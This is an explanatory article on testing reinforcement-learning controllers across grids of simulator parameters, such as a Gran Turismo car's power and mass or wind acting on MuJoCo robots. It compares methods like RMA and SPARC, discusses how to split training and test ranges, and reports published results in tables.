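# Testing learned controllers on a grid of environment parameters inside and outside the training range

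## What does it mean to test a controller on conditions it was not trained in?

A controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine's motors, brakes or steering. In reinforcement learning, a program learns this rule by trying out actions, usually in a simulator, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and adjusting the rule to collect more reward over time. Researchers call the rule a policy, and in most current work it is a neural network. Simulators are cheap and safe, but none of them matches the outside world in every detail, and conditions there also change, for example when loads vary, tyres wear or the wind picks up. Engineers therefore want to know how well a controller works in conditions that were absent from its training. One way to find out is to vary the conditions in the simulator and record the controller's score each time.

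*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2025) uses a car in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 whose engine power and mass the experimenter can set. An episode is one drive from a starting position to a fixed end point, and the return is the total reward the controller collects during that episode. Suppose the designer awards one point for every ten metres of track covered and subtracts fifty for every collision with a wall. A car that covers five kilometres and hits the wall twice then has a return of 500 − 100 = 400.

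Training starts from random network weights and uses randomly drawn situations, so the same method produces a different controller with a different random seed. Each separate training is called a run. Grooten and colleagues made three runs of each method in Gran Turismo, where computing time is expensive, and five in a lighter physics simulator. During a run, the software saves copies of the controller at intervals, called checkpoints, and an experimenter has to pick one to test.

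### The contextual Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of a single control problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, a distribution of starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. Every setting of the car's power and mass gives a slightly different process, because the same press of the throttle moves a heavy car less than a light one. A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) collects the whole family into one object. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it, in slightly lighter notation, as

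$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s \mid c), p(c)).$$

For the car, $S$ is the set of possible positions, speeds and headings, and $A$ is the set of steering, throttle and brake commands. $O$ is the set of observations the controller can receive, and the function $\phi$ produces an observation from the state and the context. $R$ is the reward and $T$ is the transition rule. $C$ is the set of contexts, each a pair of numbers for power and mass. The last two entries are the distribution of starting states in a given context, $p(s \mid c)$, and the distribution of contexts, $p(c)$. Fixing one context $c$ leaves an ordinary Markov decision process.

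The definition requires the context to stay constant within an episode, so whether a physical quantity counts as context depends on how the simulator treats it. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested simulated robots in wind that was sampled once and held for the whole trial, which counts as context, and in wind that was resampled at every time step, which is noise in the transition rule.

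To test a controller on new conditions, the experimenter chooses a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$ from $C$. A continuous range can be divided in several ways, and some make a much harder test than others. Write $G(\pi, c)$ for the average return of controller $\pi$ over many episodes in context $c$. The expected return over the test set is then

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid C_{\text{test}})}\left[\,G(\pi, c)\,\right],$$

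and $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ is the same quantity over the training set. The formula contains two averages, one over the luck of individual episodes and one over contexts, and an experiment has to estimate both. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows a typical recipe: twenty contexts for training, twenty test contexts from inside the training range and twenty from outside it, with ten episodes in each context and ten runs of each method. Each test score in that design rests on 2,000 episodes.

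### Zero-shot testing and domain randomisation

A test is zero-shot if the controller gets no further training on the test contexts. The Sonic Benchmark, built on levels of a platform video game, was not zero-shot, because it allowed up to a million time steps of training at test time, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A controller in a zero-shot test can still adjust within an episode. Kirk and colleagues allow it to use everything it has observed since the episode began, so a controller with a memory could work out from the first few bends that the car is heavy and brake earlier afterwards. It is not allowed to carry that knowledge into the next episode.

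The most common way to prepare a controller for such a test is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws a new context for each training episode. Grooten and colleagues did this by default. In their power-and-mass experiment, every training episode used a random power and mass, each between 75% and 125% of the car's normal value. The hope is that a wide enough spread of simulated conditions will include, or come close to, the conditions the controller meets later.

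A context-blind controller, which receives neither the context nor any history from which to infer it, can earn less reward than one that knows the context. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) illustrates this with a toy problem. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A controller that knows the context can earn 1 every time, but a context-blind controller averages one half if both contexts are equally likely, however long it trains. Real tasks are seldom this extreme, but a context-blind controller for the car still has to use the same braking point for light and heavy cars.

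Across five simulated tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that training on varied parameters often made controllers more robust, but it did not for a two-legged walking robot. When the test parameters varied moderately, controllers trained with fixed parameters averaged a return of 3,229, against 2,985 for those trained with varied ones. When the test parameters varied more, the averages were 2,462 and 2,468, respectively. The spread around each average was more than 300 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one kind of training is better for this robot.

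### The generalisation gap

A natural way to express how much a controller loses on unfamiliar conditions is to subtract. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as training return minus test return:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

Taken alone, the number can mislead badly. Suppose three controllers drive the car from the earlier example, with these average returns:

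| Controller | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 300 | 150 |
| B | 320 | 290 | 30 |
| C (never leaves the start line) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Controller A drives best in both sets of conditions, even though it has the largest performance gap between them. Controller C is useless despite having no gap.

The gap also combines the controller's failings with the difficulty of the test contexts. A heavy car with a weak engine covers less ground in two minutes, whichever controller drives it. If the best achievable average were 470 over the training contexts and 350 over the test contexts, a flawless controller would have a gap of 120, and most of controller A's gap of 150 would come from the cars rather than the controller. Test contexts with light, powerful cars could make the gap negative.

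Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They say the gap can separate methods whose test returns are almost equal and inform people who care more about a predictable score than a high one. The second use has some merit because benchmark tasks often differ a good deal from the eventual job, where a method with steady scores may be the safer choice.

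Some researchers use a ratio instead of a difference. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) adopt the CMDP of Kirk and colleagues and study networks that predict what an environment will do next. They train each network in one room of a four-room world, divide its prediction error in another room by its average error in training, and take the base-10 logarithm of the result. A value of 0 means no deterioration, and 1 means ten times the error. Dividing removes the units, but a network that predicts equally badly everywhere still gets 0.

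### Why testing in the training environment was the norm

For most of the field's history, researchers trained a controller in one environment and reported its return in the same one, with no separate test set. Cobbe and colleagues described this as customary in 2018. The same year, Packer, Gao and colleagues noted in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the field had no common testbed for evaluating controllers in other environments. Researchers tested this way partly because getting a controller to work at all was hard enough, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A simulator also produces unlimited new episodes, so the usual worry in machine learning, that a program has memorised a fixed set of examples, did not seem to apply.

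Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues raised an early objection in 2011, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They defined evaluation overfitting as good performance in an evaluation without good performance across the conditions that the evaluation is supposed to represent. Their main concern was that a designer with unlimited access to a simulator can adjust the learning algorithm until it suits that one environment, often without meaning to. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. An "algorithm" with the known best solution built in would beat every competitor that actually learns.

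Whiteson and colleagues proposed drawing many environments from a stated distribution and scoring the algorithm across all of them. To demonstrate this, they compared three versions of a learning algorithm that needs to know the range of its sensor readings. One version learned the range as it ran, another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a third received the true range each time. On 100 test environments from each of three families, the version that learned the range beat the fixed one and roughly matched the one given the true range. In a single environment, the designer could have found the range by trial and error and set it by hand, so learning it would have brought no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the comparison to favour the adaptive version. The comparison shows what a single-environment test can miss, but they did not intend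 it as evidence for that algorithm.

They thought that memorisation by the learned controller itself was typically not a concern, because every evaluation uses fresh data, but work with neural networks soon gave reason to doubt this. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a simulator is a deterministic program whose only source of variation is its random seed, so fresh episodes may contain little that is new. They proposed separate seeds for training and testing. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports controllers that came close to the maximum score on the one level of a Zelda-like game on which they had trained, but often did worse than random button-pressing on other levels.

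Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, still describe training and testing in identical environments as typical of traditional benchmarks. They modified Atari games, mostly to make them easier, for example by stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. People who had practised the original for ten to fifteen minutes improved on 13 of 15 modified games. The most robust of the standard neural-network controllers lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and added difficulty cannot explain these losses. Kirk and colleagues want testing on held-out contexts to become the default throughout reinforcement learning, with testing in the training environment as a special case.

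### Random seeds and adjustable parameters

Test conditions come from two kinds of simulator, and only the second permits a grid. In the first kind, a random seed determines everything about an environment at once. In CoinRun, a platform game built by Cobbe and colleagues, each seed generates a complete level with its own layout and obstacles. There are some four billion seeds, so controllers can easily be tested on new levels, which makes such environments good for detecting memorisation. Controllers trained on fewer than 4,000 CoinRun levels did substantially worse on new ones, and those trained on 16,000 still did noticeably worse. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a later benchmark from the same group, including a trial that presented levels to controllers in a fixed order. The controllers became competent on the first several levels,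 but a test on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Changing the seed cannot isolate the cause of a failure. Seeds 17 and 18 may produce levels with nothing in common, and there is no seed for "the same level with a wider gap". Kirk and colleagues conclude that when levels are set only by a seed, the only real choice is how many levels to train on. A poor test score then shows that the controller failed on new levels, but not which feature of them was responsible.

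In a parameterised environment, the experimenter sets each factor directly. Packer and colleagues tested controllers on parameter values close to those in training and on values outside the training range. Zhao and colleagues drew heat maps of return over a grid of physical changes, with the training condition at the centre. Such environments take more work because the physics engine has to accept different values. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments, of which 19 allowed variation in the dynamics.

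Varying both the car's power and its mass from 50% to 150% of normal in steps of 25 points gives five values of each and a map of 25 combinations, or cells. If training covered 75% to 125% of both, nine cells lie within the training range and sixteen outside it. An experimenter can then hold the mass at 100% and read along that row to find the power at which the controller begins to fail.

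## What does one complete evaluation of this kind look like?

Grooten and colleagues used a finer version of that 25-cell grid to compare five ways of training a driver, including their own method, SPARC ("single-phase adaptation for robust control"). The experiment is easy to follow because only two quantities vary, so every test result fits on a two-dimensional heat map. The study also includes tests without a grid, on unusual car models and on a later version of the game's physics.

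### Training and test settings

The experimenters started from one fairly standard racing car and drew its power and mass uniformly from the training range of 75% to 125%. At the start of each episode, the software placed the car on the track or just beside it, pointed it at a spot 30 metres ahead on the centre line, and gave it a starting speed between zero and about 105 km/h. An episode lasted at most 150 seconds.

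All five methods use the same learning algorithm, QR-SAC (quantile regression soft actor-critic). It trains the controller alongside "critic" networks, which estimate how much reward will follow from an action, and uses these estimates to make the controller more likely to choose good actions. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that a driver trained with QR-SAC took the top two places in every race against four of the world's best players in October 2021.

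Each power-and-mass run updated the networks six million times. Up to twenty PlayStations simulated the driving while a single graphics processor trained the networks, and Gran Turismo runs took about six days on average. At that rate, five methods with three runs each need about ninety days of training in total. The experimenters then picked one checkpoint from each run based on its scores in three settings inside the training range.

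For the test, they widened both ranges to between 50% and 150% of normal and sampled them at fixed intervals. They report a grid of up to 21 × 21 = 441 settings, which for power and mass means steps of five percentage points. Eleven of the 21 values on each axis lie within the training range of 75% to 125%. The training range therefore contains 121 settings, a little over a quarter of the grid, and the other 320 lie outside it.

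The test score is based on lap time rather than return. Because the slowest cars would dominate an average of raw lap times, Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by the time the game's built-in driver needs with the same car. The built-in driver is a conventional controller that follows a preset line around the track. A ratio of 0.98 means that the learned controller took 2% less time. A car that does not finish gets a ratio of 2.0, so a few unfinished laps can shift an average noticeably. The study also gives the percentage of settings in which the car completed the lap.

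### The five methods

The methods differ in the information that the controller receives:

| Method | During training | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | observation | observation |
| History input | observation, history | observation, history |
| RMA | observation, history, context | observation, history |
| SPARC | observation, history, context | observation, history |
| Oracle | observation, context | observation, context |

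The observation-only controller is not given the context. The history-input controller also receives the last 50 pairs of observations and actions. Grooten and colleagues took this method from *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), where a walking robot's network processed an extended history instead of only the robot's current state. The history-input controller is not trained explicitly to identify power or mass. If those quantities matter, the network has to learn from reward alone how to extract them from the history.

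RMA and SPARC use the true context during training but not afterwards. The oracle receives it throughout and serves as a reference for comparison, since a vehicle on a real road seldom has accurate readings of everything that affects its handling.

History input, RMA and SPARC all receive the same information at test time, so any difference between them must come from training. The oracle differs from SPARC in two ways, because it receives the context but not the history. If one beats the other, we can't tell which difference is responsible. The study has no sixth controller with both context and history, which would have helped.

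### How RMA and SPARC infer the context

Kumar, Fu and colleagues developed rapid motor adaptation (*RMA*, 2021) for a four-legged robot that had to walk with unknown loads over unknown ground. It relies on the same command having different results under different conditions. If a controller applies full throttle and the car gains speed slowly, the car is heavy or its engine is weak. A record of recent commands and their results therefore contains clues to the context.

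Training has two phases. In the first, a small network called the encoder converts the true context $c$ into a short list of numbers, $z = \psi(c)$. The controller receives $z$ together with the current observation and chooses an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the encoder and the controller jointly, so that $z$ comes to contain the information about the context that is useful for choosing actions. For the robot, Kumar and colleagues compressed 17 numbers describing load, motor strength, friction and terrain height into eight.

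In the second phase, the encoder and the controller stay fixed while a third network, the history adapter $g$, learns to produce the same list of numbers from the recent history $h$ alone. This is ordinary supervised learning, because in a simulator the true context is always available and supplies the right answer. Training reduces the squared error

$$\lVert g(h) - \psi(c) \rVert^2.$$

At test time $g(h)$ takes the place of $\psi(c)$, and the controller no longer needs the context.

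The adapter does not have to identify the context exactly. A car with 20% more power and 20% more mass accelerates much like the standard car, and confusing the two does no harm where they need to be driven the same way. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 56.5% for a variant that estimated the physical parameters themselves.

To collect the adapter's training data, Kumar and colleagues let the robot act on the adapter's estimates from the start, when they were still poor. If the robot had walked with the true encoding, the data would have contained only competent walking, and the adapter would have been unprepared for the consequences of its own errors.

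SPARC has the same parts but trains them all at once. The controller drives using the adapter's current estimate, and the software stores each step with the true context. Reinforcement learning on batches of these steps improves an "expert" version of the controller, which receives the encoder's output for the true context. At the same time, the adapter is trained to match the encoder's current output. The software then copies the expert's network, except for the encoder, into the version that drives, so the two differ only in the source of their context encoding.

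The adapter in SPARC has to track an encoder that is still changing, but the experimenter doesn't have to decide when the first phase is finished or which checkpoint to freeze, and can continue training for as long as they like. The history starts empty in every episode, so the test remains zero-shot.

Single-phase training dates from at least 2022, when Fu, Cheng and Pathak used it in *Deep Whole-Body Control* for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. They worried that the encoder might rely on facts about the context that could not be inferred from any history, so they added a penalty that pulls the encoder towards numbers the adapter can predict. In their simulated tests, the robot survived 97.4% of the time, against 95.2% with RMA. SPARC has no such penalty, and its encoder learns from reward alone. Grooten and colleagues did not include the earlier method in their comparison,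 so their results are evidence about how one-phase training compares with two-phase training, but not about which one-phase design is better.

Kumar and colleagues tested RMA under randomly drawn conditions rather than on a grid. They used ranges slightly wider than the training ranges, such as loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6, and occasionally redrew the conditions mid-episode. They obtained one average per method: 73.5% for RMA, 76.2% for a controller given the true conditions, and 62.4% for one trained with domain randomisation alone. These averages rank the methods but don't show which combinations of load and friction make the robot fall.

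### Results for power and mass

The table gives the average lap-time ratio (lower is better) inside and outside the training range, and the percentage of settings outside the range in which the controller completed a lap. The number after each ± is the standard error, an estimate of how much the average would typically change if the experimenters repeated everything with new runs.

| Method | Ratio inside | Ratio outside | Laps completed outside |
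|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0.9924 ± 0.0028 | 1.0131 ± 0.0136 | 98.75% |
| History input | 0.9868 ± 0.0017 | 1.0135 ± 0.0013 | 98.33% |
| RMA | 0.9810 ± 0.0002 | 1.0004 ± 0.0030 | 99.17% |
| SPARC | 0.9810 ± 0.0002 | 0.9907 ± 0.0011 | 99.90% |
| Oracle | 0.9811 ± 0.0004 | 0.9962 ± 0.0067 | 99.27% |

Inside the training range, RMA, SPARC and the oracle were tied at 1.9% faster than the built-in driver, or a little over two seconds on a two-minute lap. RMA and SPARC had to infer the power and mass that the oracle received directly, but this did not measurably slow them. The observation-only controller was about 1% slower than these three. Almost every car finished under every method.

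The tie does not hold outside the training range. There, SPARC stays about 1% ahead of the built-in driver, RMA only matches it, and the observation-only and history-input controllers fall behind. The history-input controller is faster than the observation-only one inside the range but not outside it. The oracle's average is between SPARC's and RMA's, and its standard error is larger than its distance from either.

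If each of the three runs drove one scored lap in each of the 320 outside cells, each method drove 960 laps. The published completion percentages fit that assumption exactly, and they imply that SPARC failed to finish one lap, the oracle seven, RMA eight, the observation-only controller twelve and the history-input controller sixteen. All five methods could drive nearly every car on the grid, so the comparison of reliability depends on a few dozen unfinished laps.

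A heat map shows the power and mass settings for those laps. Grooten and colleagues put power on the horizontal axis and mass on the vertical axis, colour each cell by average lap time, and draw a dashed box around the training range. A cell is black if at least one of the three runs at that setting failed to finish. For the observation-only controller, the history-input controller and RMA, the black cells cluster in the bottom right-hand corner, where light cars have strong engines. SPARC has only one black cell.

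This corner is probably hard because the car has far more power for its weight than any car in training. The most extreme training car had 125% of normal power and 75% of normal mass, which gave it 1.67 times the standard power-to-weight ratio. At 150% power and 50% mass, the ratio is 3 times the standard. The car reaches each bend much faster than any training car did, and small throttle mistakes have larger effects. In the opposite corner, the ratio is a third of the standard, which is also far outside the training range, but the car is slow and easy to keep on the road.

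The study's appendix repeats the map with each lap time divided by the built-in driver's time. On the map of raw times, cells with heavy, low-powered cars look bad for every method because those cars are slow. The ratio removes most of that effect, so it better reflects how well the controller drives. On the ratio map, SPARC beats the built-in driver over a larger area outside the training range than any other method does.

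Grooten and colleagues suggest that SPARC could beat the oracle because some knowledge of the recent past helps when the current observation is incomplete. That may be part of the answer, but the same benefit should also appear inside the training range, where the two perform equally well. Another possibility is that the oracle's privileged input hurts its performance. At 150% power, its network receives a number larger than any in training, and nothing in training determined how it should respond. SPARC's adapter also receives unfamiliar histories, but it never receives that number directly. Grooten and colleagues do not test either explanation.

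They explain SPARC's lead over RMA differently, in their discussion of the tests on unusual car models. RMA's adapter learns to imitate one frozen encoder and may fit some parts of the context space better than others, whereas SPARC's adapter learns from a succession of encoders. This would explain why the methods score equally inside the training range but differ outside it. One could test this by training several RMA adapters against different frozen encoders and measuring how much their scores vary, but the study does not include this experiment.

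### Results in wind

The second set of experiments replaces the car with three robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, Hopper has a single leg, and Walker2d walks on two. The context is the wind, whose horizontal and vertical components the software draws at the start of each episode. The score is the return, so higher is now better.

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, in *SPARC*, their public code repository, list the exact ranges. HalfCheetah trained in horizontal winds from −2.5 to 2.5 and vertical winds from −5 to 5, where the sign gives the direction. For Hopper and Walker2d, the horizontal range was −10 to 10 and the vertical range −2.5 to 2.5. Every test range is twice as wide as the training range, as it was for power and mass. These are the average returns in winds outside the training range, rounded to whole points, with standard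 errors:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 5,725 ± 1,625 | 1,274 ± 134 | 2,496 ± 221 |
| History input | 8,760 ± 162 | 1,367 ± 68 | 1,535 ± 144 |
| RMA | 9,034 ± 634 | 1,308 ± 46 | 2,306 ± 222 |
| SPARC | 10,018 ± 476 | 1,348 ± 54 | 2,528 ± 264 |
| Oracle | 7,821 ± 1,157 | 1,710 ± 99 | 2,325 ± 576 |

SPARC has its best result on HalfCheetah, where it scores about 1,000 points more than RMA and over 4,000 more than the observation-only controller. The oracle comes fourth there, even though it receives the exact wind.

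On Hopper, the oracle scored highest, more than 340 points ahead of the history-input controller, with SPARC a close third. The four methods without access to the context at test time scored within 100 points of one another. Knowing the wind evidently helps this robot, but none of the methods that had to infer it recovered much of the benefit.

SPARC also has the highest average on Walker2d, but it leads the observation-only controller by only 32 points, and both averages have standard errors of more than 200. Grooten and colleagues are correct that SPARC has the highest average on two of the three robots, but only the HalfCheetah result gives much support to the idea that it copes better with unfamiliar wind. The ranking of the other methods also changes from robot to robot. The observation-only controller is second on Walker2d and last on the other two, while the history-input controller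 is second on Hopper and last on Walker2d.

The Walker2d heat maps show a band of high returns on the side where the horizontal wind pushes the robot forwards. Some winds outside the training range therefore make the task easier. This doesn't show in the average over all cells outside that range, which also includes headwinds that make the task harder.

For HalfCheetah, Grooten and colleagues also subtract RMA's average return from SPARC's in each cell and plot the difference, with green where SPARC is better and purple where RMA is. Most of the map is green, both inside and outside the training range. This map makes the two methods easier to compare because it removes the difficulty that a given wind poses for both. The separate maps are still needed to see whether either method runs well in that wind.

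Grooten and colleagues tuned the history length, and the comparison they published to support their choice of 50 steps uses SPARC's average return in winds outside the training range. They then compare SPARC with the other methods in those same conditions, so the test was not entirely separate from the design of the controller. The effect may be small, since Kumar and colleagues had already used 50 steps for their robot.

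It is also unclear how many runs were used for the wind maps. The main text gives five runs per method, both for the averages in the table and for the HalfCheetah difference map. The appendix contains the full set of maps for all three robots and describes each cell as an average over three runs. The maps may use only a subset of the runs, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. The wind environments and the code for all five methods are public, so other researchers can repeat this part of the study with more runs. They cannot repeat the power and mass tests, because the Gran Turismo code is proprietary and the game runs only on PlayStation consoles.

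## How can a continuous range of conditions be split into training and test settings?

Grooten and colleagues trained on all combinations of power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal and tested on 441 settings spanning a wider range of both. They could instead have trained on the standard car alone, on nine chosen cars, or on cars that differ from the standard one in either power or mass, but not both. Each choice changes which test settings are new to the controller and how they differ from the training settings.

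### Four shapes of training set

Kirk and colleagues start by treating each parameter separately. The experimenter can train on one value, a few values or a whole range, and then test inside or outside the trained values. When the parameters are set separately, the training set is a single point, a small set of points or a full box. The experimenter can also link two parameters, so that the permitted values of one depend on the other. For example, if only one parameter at a time can differ from its normal value, the training set is shaped like an L or a cross.

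| Training set | Interpolation | Combinatorial interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | None | None | Every other setting |
| A few points | Values between the trained ones | Trained values in new pairings | Values beyond the lowest or highest trained one |
| Full box | Every setting in the box | None | Every setting outside the box |
| L or cross | Settings on the arms | The rest of the rectangle that the arms span | Every setting outside that rectangle |

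Extrapolation can involve one parameter or several. On the power-and-mass grid, 220 of the 320 cells outside the training box have one parameter out of range, and the other 100 have both. According to Kirk and colleagues, a test gets harder as more parameters fall outside the values used in training, so an average over all 320 cells mixes two levels of difficulty.

The table assumes that each parameter's values have an order. Car brands, for example, have no order, so no brand lies between two others. Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordered parameter as probably the easiest test, followed by new pairings that involve an unordered parameter, then extrapolation along an ordered parameter, and finally categories that never occurred in training.

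Their example of linked ranges uses friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. On a plot of friction against gravity, the training settings form two sides of a square that meet at (1, 1). Other points on the plot fall into these classes:

| Friction, gravity | Type of test |
|---|---|
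| (0.5, 1) | Interpolation |
| (0.8, 0.8) | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.9) | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Extrapolation in friction |
| (1.1, 1.5) | Extrapolation in both |

Kirk and colleagues' definition of combinatorial interpolation does not quite fit their own examples. It refers to the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest region without dents that contains the set. For the L-shaped training set, the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Two of their examples, (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), lie outside this triangle. The examples fit a looser rule, also used in the tables above, which requires each value to have occurred in training, but not necessarily together with the other.

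A tyre's grip per kilogram of car is proportional to friction times gravity, and in training this product never falls below 0.5. It is 0.64 at (0.8, 0.8), a level of grip that also occurs in training, but only 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5). A car there has half the grip of the most slippery training car, even though friction of 0.5 and gravity of 0.5 each occur separately in training.

A cross extends the arms in both directions from the normal setting and leaves four untrained corners instead of one. If the arms are thin, gravity never changes while friction is away from its normal value, so the controller cannot learn that the two vary independently. Thicker arms include some settings where both differ from normal, which gives the controller some evidence of this and makes the untrained combinations easier.

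### Training on a single point

Training on a single setting of the environment parameters requires the most extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues found that benchmarks of this type mostly vary the scene's appearance rather than its physics, because the task is otherwise so hard. Ordinary training doesn't optimize a controller's behavior at parameter values absent from training, so success there depends on knowledge from some other source.

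Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, spell out one set of sufficient assumptions. The controller knows the context, the physics changes smoothly with it, and the designer can calculate how a small change in context would alter the next state and the reward. The simulator runs only in the training context $c_0$. For every recorded step, the software then calculates roughly where the same action would have led in a nearby context $c$:

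$$s'_c \approx s'_{c_0} + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0).$$

The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, so it works best close to $c_0$. For example, a car pushed by a force of 1 has an acceleration of 1 divided by its mass. If $c_0$ is a mass of 1, the straight line gives 0.9 instead of the true 0.909 at a mass of 1.1, and 0.8 instead of 0.833 at a mass of 1.2. Doubling the distance from $c_0$ nearly quadruples the error. Chapman and colleagues prove more generally that the error in the estimates of future reward grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context.

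Chapman and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training at $c_0$ and with training in nearby contexts run in the simulator. On a running robot with an adjustable target speed, calculated and simulated data worked about equally well for most targets. Up to a target of 2, both achieved nearly the same return as in the training context. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best. They therefore show that simulating one context can be enough to train for nearby ones, provided that the designer's equations supply the missing information about them.

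### What "held out" means in a continuous range

In most of machine learning, a held-out example is one that was absent from the training data. This definition is much less useful when parameters are continuous, because a random draw almost never hits a given value exactly. Every cell on the grid would count as held out from SPARC's training, including the standard car at 100% power and 100% mass.

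Suppose that training lasts 10,000 episodes. Cars within one percentage point of the standard car on both parameters occupy a 2 × 2 square in a 50 × 50 box, or 0.16% of it. The controller would drive about 16 such cars during training. They handle almost exactly like the standard car, so a test at the standard setting is new only in that its exact parameter values never came up in training.

The 121 cells inside the training range therefore measure fit, or how well the controller has learned the conditions it trained on. This is worth measuring because a controller may have trained too briefly or learned part of the range poorly. But a good score there is poor evidence that it can handle conditions missing from its training. Kirk and colleagues make the same criticism of tests on generated game levels where training uses all but a few reserved seeds. Such tests can detect memorisation but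 show little else about generalisation.

An experimenter can test interpolation by leaving a gap in the training range, with training values on both sides of it. For example, they could train the controller on cars with 75–90% or 110–125% of normal power, at any mass in the range, and test it on cars with power between those two ranges. With steps of five percentage points, the gap contains three power values (95%, 100% and 105%) and eleven masses, or 33 cells.

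Removing only a square from the middle of the box tests combinatorial interpolation instead. If training excludes cars with both power and mass between 90% and 110%, the controller still trains on cars with 100% power, but only ones that are lighter or heavier than normal.

The other way is to train on only a few points. Three values each of power and mass, at 75%, 100% and 125%, give nine training cars. The remaining 112 cells inside the box then test interpolation, because each has at least one value that never occurred in training. Repeating the experiment with 25 or 100 cars would show how many training contexts the method needs. Kirk and colleagues recommend measuring this because new contexts can be expensive outside a simulator. But each repetition needs its own training runs, and a run in Gran Turismo takes about six days.

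### The deterministic, random and extreme ranges of 2018

An early systematic comparison of splits appears in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Packer and colleagues built three versions of each of six simulated tasks. In the deterministic version (D), all parameters keep their default values. In the random version (R), the simulator draws each parameter from an interval around the default at the start of every episode. In the extreme version (E), it draws each one from two further intervals, just below and just above the random one. These are the values for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner:

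| Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a controller trained on D would struggle on R and fail on E. Every parameter in an extreme episode is outside its random interval, so E consists only of the corners of the wider box. For HalfCheetah, R and E each fill one eighth of that box. The remaining three quarters, where only one or two parameters are out of range, is in neither R nor E. A full grid like that of Grooten and colleagues includes these settings.

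Packer and colleagues trained on each of the three versions and tested on each, which gives nine pairings. Two of the six algorithms were standard ones, A2C and PPO. The other four added a generalisation technique, either EPOpt or RL², to one of these. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest returns, here the worst 10% after an initial phase. RL² gives the controller a memory that lasts over two episodes in the same environment, so that it can learn how the environment behaves. Packer and colleagues scored only the second episode, which gave RL² an advantage that a strict zero-shot test would not allow.

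Each controller trained for 15,000 episodes and then faced 1,000 test episodes. The score was the percentage in which it reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres. Three summary scores condense the results. "Default" is training and testing on D, and "interpolation" is training and testing on R. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three success rates: trained on D and tested on R, trained on D and tested on E, and trained on R and tested on E. These are the averages over the six tasks and five repetitions, in per cent:

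| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt-A2C | feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt-A2C | recurrent | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt-PPO | feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
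| EPOpt-PPO | recurrent | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| RL²-A2C | recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL²-PPO | recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

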